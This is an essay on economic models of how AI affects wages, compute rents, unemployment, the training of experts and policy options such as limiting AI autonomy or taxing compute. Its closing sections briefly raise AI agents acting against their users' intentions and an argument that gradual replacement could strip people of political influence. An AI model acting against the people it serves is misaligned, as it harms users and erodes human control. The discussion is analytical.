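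The wages below come from the model's formulas, with values from one of Ide and Talamàs's diagrams. Problems are spread evenly, so anyone with knowledge (a, b) solves a share a × b of them. A human has knowledge (0.5, 0.6) and solves 30 percent alone. Giving help takes half a unit of time.

| AI's knowledge | Wage if partial solutions combine | Wage if only whole solutions can be shared |
|---|---|---|
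| No AI | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| (1, 0) | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| (1, 0.3) | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| (1, 0.6) | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| (1, 1), or AGI | 0.65 | 0.65 |

An AI with knowledge (1, 0), all of one kind and none of the other, is as jagged as possible. It can't solve any problem alone, so it rents for nothing. One human can help two such agents, since each request takes half her time. If partial solutions combine, she only has to supply the second kind of knowledge, so 60 percent of the problems get solved and she earns 0.60 from each agent, or 1.20 in total. If they don't combine, the AI's expertise is useless and she must solve each problem herself, so she earns 0.30 from each agent, or 0.60 in total. She would earn the same 0.60 with agents that knew nothing, because her only gain is that answering a question takes less time than doing a whole job.

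Under AGI, she does the job and the AI advises her. She gets stuck 70 percent of the time, and each request takes half a unit of AI time, so the advice costs 0.35. Every problem gets solved, and she keeps 0.65. An AI agent working alone would have spent a full unit of time on that job, so her wage is the value of the AI time she saves, as in Restrepo's model.

Between these two cases, wages fall and then rise. If partial solutions can be combined, her wage falls as AI improves in the field where she is stronger, until the AI catches up with her there. It then rises because she benefits from better advice. If only whole solutions can be shared, her wage falls from 0.60 to about 0.36 and starts to recover before the AI catches up.

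Ide and Talamàs prove more generally that improving AI in a field where it already outperforms people raises wages or leaves them unchanged. Improving it in a field where people are better lowers wages if partial solutions combine and people work with AI. If partial solutions don't combine, improving AI in that field can raise wages, particularly when AI is far ahead in its strong field. Jagged AI is best for workers if partial solutions combine and people are strong enough in the field where AI is weak. AGI is best for them if partial solutions don't combine and people are weak enough in the field where AI is strong.

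This makes the condition for Brynjolfsson's warning more precise, but nobody knows how often that condition holds. Ide and Talamàs cite a review of skin cancer diagnosis in which people and AI together did better than either alone, and a field experiment on innovation that found similar gains from working with AI. Neither study shows whether the teams solved problems that neither member would have solved alone.

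The example also shows how wages and the labor share can move in opposite directions. Compute is plentiful here only if there are more than five units per person. Under AGI, each unit rents for 1, so compute owners receive more than 5 for every 0.65 that a worker earns. Labor's share drops from 100 percent without AI to less than 12 percent, although the wage more than doubles. Wages are highest with the most jagged AI, and workers receive all the income, but total output is at most 1.20 per person, less than a quarter of the output under AGI, which exceeds 5.65.

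### If the work runs out

A worker who saves AI time earns something only if there is another use for that time. Ide and Talamàs assume in both of their models that production opportunities never run out, so there is always another use. They acknowledge in their first paper that the model doesn't explain where these opportunities come from.

In an extension of that paper, Ide and Talamàs consider a compute glut, in which there is more compute than opportunities. Everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, while those who know more still handle the problems it can't solve. In the example with knowledge spread evenly from 0 to 1, AI with knowledge of 0.425 would put about 43 percent of people out of work, and AI with knowledge of 0.85 would do the same to 85 percent. The person with no knowledge, who gained from advanced autonomous AI when opportunities were plentiful, earns nothing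 in the glut.

AI that can solve every problem changes the results even without a glut. In the same example, the most knowledgeable person earns 2.00 as long as she can solve problems the AI can't. Once the AI can solve them all, nobody needs her help, and her wage drops to 1.00, the rent of an AI agent, which is less than the 1.58 she earned before AI. A person who knows nothing earns 0.50, up from 0.36 before AI, because there is still enough work for everyone and the AI can help her with every problem.

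In his discussion at the Banco de España, Garicano compared these cases in two tables, one for plentiful opportunities and one for a compute glut. The following table combines them.

| | Basic AI | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, plentiful opportunities | AI displaces workers and top experts gain | People work with AI advisers |
| Autonomous, compute glut | People who know less than the AI lose their jobs and top experts gain | AI does most or all of the work |
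| Non-autonomous, either case | AI helps novices with harder problems | Everyone works with AI and wages become more equal |

A glut therefore causes unemployment only if AI is autonomous. If every job still needs a person, human time is the scarce resource and all income goes to labor. Garicano (2025) gives the example of radiology in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 AI models were beating radiologists on some benchmarks. Yet Garicano reports that demand for radiologists and their wages are at record highs, because unusual cases and legal liability keep a person involved in each case. This supports his point about autonomy, but it can't show how long radiology will continue to need a person.

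With autonomous AI, a glut shifts income to whoever owns the scarce opportunities. Garicano argues that this gives entrepreneurs a reason to create more of them. Doing so has a cost, C, which covers turning a vague need into a job that AI can attempt, with the right data and a way to check the result. If C is less than z_AI, the average value of what an AI agent produces alone, entrepreneurs keep creating opportunities until compute is scarce again. Its rental price is then

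r = z_AI − C.

If C is higher than that, nobody creates new opportunities and the glut remains. People therefore become redundant only if AI is autonomous, compute exceeds the available opportunities, and new opportunities cost too much to create.

Garicano's condition keeps wages above zero, but they can still be low. In the example with advanced AI at 0.85, a person with no knowledge earns half of what compute rents for. She earns 0.43 if opportunities are free, 0.30 if each costs 0.25, and only 0.05 if each costs 0.75. Garicano also assumes that every new opportunity has the same cost and value. If later ones need scarce land, or customers value them less, creating them could stop being profitable. But AI could also do much of the preparation, and then the cost of each opportunity, C, would fall as compute got cheaper, making a glut harder to reach.

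In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025) discuss what would happen if the price of intelligence approached zero. They say that workers in some types of labor could then struggle to earn wages, but that firms could also use such AI to create new tasks for people.

### Does automation have to stop somewhere?

Michael Wong, an economist at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *The Skill Content of AI* (2026) that the task-based papers give no structural reason for automation to stop at any point, and that Ide and Talamàs "sharpen the question without resolving it." In their models, AI's knowledge is a number that the modeler chooses, and nothing prevents it from reaching 1.

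Wong argues that AI learns from records, and that no record contains what a person learns by living through a situation. A teacher, for example, may use such knowledge to notice the moment a student stops listening. Some tasks require this knowledge and nothing else can substitute for it, so people would still do them however cheap compute became. As AI took over other work, people would spend more of their income on these tasks, and the pay for them would rise.

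His evidence includes an experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group had to combine an interview with company data. Those using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those working without it. But GPT-4 is a 2023 model, so its failure is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

The best reply to Wong comes from Restrepo's model, in which human work keeps its value even though AI can do all of it. People still earn wages because compute is scarce, so human work can keep its value even if automation never stops. Restrepo also suspects that AI could provide the human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that knows a patient perfectly, never tires and is always available, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human. He thinks tasks that seem to need a person are ones that take a great deal of compute. Wong would answer that no amount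 of compute can replace the experience AI lacks. They disagree about whether an AI needs that experience itself or only has to produce results that people value as much.

Restrepo's reply holds only while compute has a price. If AI is autonomous and there is a glut of compute, saving compute is worth nothing, and people would keep their jobs only if they could do something AI could not.

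## What the models imply for policy, and what they leave out

A government could allow AI only to advise people, even when the AI could do the work itself. Ide and Talamàs end their first paper by saying that this would reduce inequality but also output, compared with letting AI work autonomously. They don't recommend either option. They treat the two cases as extremes, because most products fall between them. Harvey, an AI tool for lawyers, automates much document review but can't argue a case in court.

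### Limiting AI to advice

Economists usually justify regulation by pointing to a market failure, such as pollution that the polluter doesn't pay for. Ide and Talamàs's model has no such failure. Firms compete, they can see how knowledgeable each person is, and people affect one another only through prices. Under these conditions, Ide and Talamàs prove that the market outcome with autonomous AI is efficient, meaning that no other arrangement of people and compute would produce more. When basic AI draws a good solver away from a novice, the novice loses, but the solver adds more to output in her new role than in her old one.

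A limit on autonomy can therefore only reduce output, so the only argument for it is distributional: the least knowledgeable people gain. The owners of compute would have strong reason to oppose the limit, because the rental price of compute falls to zero and they lose all their income. The most knowledgeable people would also oppose it, since they earn more with autonomous AI.

The case for a limit also depends on how good AI is. In the example where knowledge is spread evenly, a limit lowers total wages when AI is basic and raises them when it is advanced. A government that cared about total wages would therefore wait until AI was advanced to impose a limit, but the limit would then reduce output by more.

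### Taxing compute instead

A government could also allow autonomous AI and tax the income from compute. Ide and Talamàs do not analyze this option, but one can infer its effects from their model. The amount of compute in the model is fixed, so its owners rent all of it out as long as they keep some of the rent. A tax that leaves them some of the rent therefore doesn't change anyone's job or any firm's output.

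Suppose there are three AI agents per person and AI's knowledge is 0.85. The government takes one-sixth of compute income and divides it equally among everyone. The amounts below are per person.

| | Autonomous AI, no tax | Advice only | Autonomous AI, taxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of a person with knowledge 0 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Income of a person with knowledge 1 | 2.00 | 1.24 | 2.43 |
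| Income of compute owners | 2.55 | 0 | 2.13 |
| Total output | 3.26 | 0.87 | 3.26 |

The person with no knowledge does equally well under the tax and the limit, and everyone else does better under the tax. In this example, a government that can collect the tax and pay out the revenue has no distributional reason to restrict AI's autonomy.

The result depends on treating compute like land, which exists whether or not anyone taxes it. But people build data centers because they expect to profit from them. Public-finance economists therefore separate the normal return, which investors need to invest, from rents, which are anything they earn beyond that. Taxing the normal return discourages investment, but taxing rents does not. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, apply this distinction to AI and advise against taxing compute too early.

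Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines replace much human work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Labor taxes then raise little, however high the rate, because they can't take more than labor's share of income. Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes, which don't discourage new investment and still reach the owners of capital when they spend. Taxes on AI services, such as a charge per token (the unit of text that language models process), would fit this stage if only final consumers paid them.

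In the second stage, AGI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes that involve no human consumption. Consumption taxes then miss much of the economy, and taxing AGI capital directly becomes the main way to give people a share. The government must choose how much of that capital to take each year and how much to leave to grow. In a simple version of the problem, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at about 4 percent.

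Korinek and Lockwood's objection to an early compute tax is sound, but it applies more strongly to a limit on autonomy. In the example, compute owners keep five-sixths of their rent under the tax and none under the limit. If that rent has to cover the cost of building the compute, the limit would discourage investment more than the tax.

Other economists reach different conclusions about when to tax AI. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start considering a switch to manual ones. Ide and Talamàs's model has no manual jobs, so workers in it can't make that switch. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) separates hardware, such as compute and robots, from AI software because taxes on the two have different effects. In Ide and Talamàs's model, this distinction disappears because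 competition between AI providers leaves all the income with hardware owners.

### Steering AI toward workers

Taxes and transfers redistribute the gains from technology without changing the technology itself. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson would rather change what developers build. They favor pro-worker technology, which they define as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They sort technological change into five kinds: it can make labor more productive, make capital more productive, automate tasks, level differences in expertise, or create new tasks. They regard only the creation of new tasks as clearly good for workers, because it generates demand for expertise that people don't yet have.

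Acemoglu and colleagues think markets underinvest in such technology because firms' and developers' incentives don't match workers' interests, past choices shape later ones, and the industry is biased toward automation. They consider nine policy directions, including investment in health care and education, tax reform, antitrust enforcement and property rights for workers in their own expertise. These proposals address failures that Ide and Talamàs's model doesn't contain, because in that model AI's abilities are given and firms already put them to their most productive use.

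In *wtf is pro worker ai*, Joshua Gans, a co-author of *Genius on Demand*, objects that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson never make clear what pro-worker AI is, though he shares their wish for technology that makes incomes more equal. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, takes up his critique and adds that no policy plan can determine a technology's effects on jobs, because millions of business decisions shape those effects.

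Ide and Talamàs's results support part of Gans's objection. An AI adviser raises a novice's wage and can lower an expert's, so whether it is pro-worker depends on the worker. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson partly allow for this because they don't count the leveling of expertise as clearly good for workers. But a regulator who followed their approach would still have to predict which products will create new tasks, and developers often don't know this themselves.

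### Who trains the next experts

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide 2025) provides a reason to intervene that doesn't depend on distribution. Ide drops the assumption that each person's knowledge is fixed and asks where experts come from. He revised the paper substantially in 2026, and this account follows the revised version except where noted.

People in this model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts need routine tasks done, and either novices or machines can do them. A novice who works beside an expert picks up that expert's tacit knowledge and has the same skill in the next period. Each expert who produces needs more than one novice, so there are only enough novices for the best experts. Their skills therefore spread, the least skilled experts drop out, and the economy grows by a factor of

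(novices per expert)^θ

in each generation in the long run. The exponent θ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when exceptional skill is less rare.

Automating more entry-level tasks raises output at first. Machines do the tasks better, and the novices whom top experts no longer hire work for other experts, who can then start producing. But these novices now learn from less skilled experts and later pass on less, so growth slows permanently even though every novice still has a job.

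Ide illustrates this with an example in which novices per expert fall from 1.7 to 1.2 and θ is 0.5. The example's figures are not estimates. Output immediately rises by 68 percent, but growth drops from about 30 percent per generation to about 10 percent. Within three generations, output is slightly below what it would have been without the new machines. If each generation's income counts for about two-thirds as much as the previous one's, total welfare falls by more than 17 percent.

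Firms can automate too much because novices can't pay the full value of what they learn. A place beside a top expert may be worth far more than the work a novice does there. The novice has no savings, and lenders won't lend against know-how they can't verify or repossess. The most she can do is work for free, but a top expert still prefers the machine because it does the task better. The expert therefore ignores part of the income that the novice, and those she later trains, would have earned. Ide notes that this could help explain why McKinsey accepts only 0.6 percent of applicants, although firms like McKinsey also use selection to find the most able people.

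Most of the evidence for the mechanism comes from research outside AI. Ide cites a 2006 study by Paul Oyer, which found that economists who graduated in weak job markets started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards. The study supports the idea that a first job has lasting effects, but worse mentors may not be the cause, because lower-ranked departments also give their staff less time and money for research. Nobody has yet tracked which firms and mentors young people end up with when AI removes an entry-level job.

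In the December 2025 version, Ide calculated that automating entry-level work could take 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points off annual growth in US output per person. The 2026 version omits this estimate and an analysis of AI co-pilots. In that analysis, co-pilots could help people who had missed out on early training but might also give juniors less reason to train. Limiting AI's autonomy would therefore protect entry-level work but not necessarily learning.

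The 2026 version also specifies more carefully when automation does harm. Automation lowers welfare only if people give enough weight to the future. If machines save experts so much time that they take on more projects, top experts may hire more novices and growth may speed up. Technology that creates new tasks for novices raises both output and growth, and automating tasks that teach novices nothing doesn't weaken training. Ide reads the early evidence on generative AI as pointing more to displacement than to experts taking on more projects, but that evidence covers only a few years.

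He therefore thinks governments should consider whom juniors work with as well as how many have jobs, and should look most closely at tools that automate entry-level tasks. If a tool damages training enough, their options include taxing or limiting some of its uses, subsidizing junior jobs with good mentors, and supporting apprenticeships or programs modeled on medical residencies.

### Rival accounts of the training problem

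Garicano and Luis Rayo also study apprenticeship, but the obstacle in their 2025 model is that a novice can't promise to stay once she is trained. Experts therefore hand over their knowledge slowly, and novices do low-paid work in return. AI makes this arrangement harder to sustain by doing that entry-level work. It can also help by making expertise more valuable, which gives novices more reason to stay until they have all of it. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues point out in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (2026) that nobody outside the relationship gains or loses in Garicano and Rayo's model. Training can therefore disappear without giving the government an obvious reason to step in.

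In a University of Chicago working paper, Afrouzi and colleagues trace the problem to the labor market as a whole. Workers in their model learn by doing tasks, and they gain skills that are useful at any firm in the industry. How fast they learn depends on how many tasks all firms together leave to workers. One firm's decision to automate barely affects the speed of learning, so firms ignore that effect, and no single worker can accept a pay cut large enough to change a firm's decision.

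If people can learn enough on the job, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In one, firms automate little, and workers learn a lot and become skilled managers, who create new tasks for the next workers. In the other, firms automate heavily and people learn little. Cheaper AI improves the first state, because it helps managers create tasks, but it worsens the second and can push the economy into what Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap". Profits are about the same in both states, so firms have little reason to leave the worse one.

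The two models imply different remedies. Ide argues that novices would pay for good training places if they could borrow, which suggests that loans repaid from later earnings would address the cause. In Afrouzi and colleagues' model, such loans would not be enough, because the problem is coordination among many firms and workers. They propose a tax on automation profits and a subsidy at the same rate for creating new tasks. They warn that a general tax on AI could backfire, because managers also use AI to create those tasks.

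The fall in junior hiring at firms that use AI would fit either account, as well as Garicano and Rayo's. To tell them apart, researchers would have to test whether firms keep entry-level posts when there are better ways to pay for training. Loans might help preserve those posts in Ide's model but would do little in the Chicago one.

### What the models leave out

Who owns the compute matters most for the choice between autonomy and equality. Ide and Talamàs report compute income separately from wages but do not specify its owners. In the example with three advanced agents per person, equal ownership would give everybody 2.55 on top of their wages. The person with no knowledge would then have 2.98 with autonomous AI and 0.85 under a limit on autonomy, so she would oppose the limit too. Korinek and Lockwood discuss spreading ownership through public investment funds and schemes to give everyone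 a stake in AI companies. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for taxes that would give the public part-ownership of companies that make generative AI.

Ide and Talamàs assume that competition among AI developers is strong. They quote Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI company Perplexity, who argues that nobody wants to pay for a model when somebody else offers a better one for less. If one company dominated, it could charge for advice that is free in their economic model and keep much of what the least knowledgeable people would otherwise gain. A limit on AI autonomy might then mainly benefit the company that sells the advice. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's call for antitrust enforcement is relevant here, as is Korinek and Lockwood's advice to tax rents from market concentration heavily.

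The joint model also compares the economy before AI with the economy after everyone has adjusted. A solver who returns to routine work does so at once, without a job search or retraining. Ide's paper on training follows the economy over generations, but novices in it still find new mentors immediately. Acemoglu and Restrepo both give more attention to the period in between, when adoption may be slow or wages may drop suddenly. A policy that looks unnecessary once everyone has adjusted, such as temporary income support, may matter a great deal during that period.

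The model also leaves out AI that acts against its users' intentions. An agent either solves a problem or fails, and a failure loses only the output of that job. Ide and Talamàs quote the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who said that AI agents would sign contracts and hire people, but they use the quotation to show why autonomy matters for the economy. Korinek and Lockwood mention existential risk and set it aside. Researchers in AI safety treat such harm as a central reason to limit autonomy. Adding it to the model would change the efficiency result. If each autonomous agent caused expected harm d to other people, an agent working alone would be worth z_AI − d to society, but firms would still count the full z_AI. They would use too many agents, and some limit on autonomy could raise welfare even if nobody cared about inequality.

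Finally, the models leave out the political influence that people have because others need their work. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI becomes cheaper and better in these roles, competition will push firms and governments to replace people one role at a time, without any AI having to rebel. People would then have less to spend, and governments that relied on revenue from AI would have less reason to listen to them. These losses would reinforce each other, because those who gained economic power could use it to change laws and public opinion, until people could no longer reverse the process.

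In a reply to the paper, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, said he thought this outcome was implausible if developers could make each AI system do what its designers intend at little extra cost, because people who hold votes, property or office today could then use AI to see the danger coming and protect their interests. Kulveit and colleagues think that well-behaved systems are not enough, because anyone who holds back to preserve human influence loses out to competitors who don't.

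Oil states offer an imperfect comparison. Some political scientists argue that governments funded by oil answer less to their citizens because they need less tax from them. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. If AI income works in a similar way, it matters whether countries decide how to share it while governments still depend on people's work. Korinek and Lockwood also favor building institutions for sharing AI income early, though for economic reasons.

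Kulveit and colleagues' argument also weakens the case for taxing compute instead of limiting AI autonomy. With the tax, people would depend on the government to keep paying them, whereas the limit would keep their work necessary. But the limit lasts only as long as a government enforces it, and the owners of compute would gain from its repeal.
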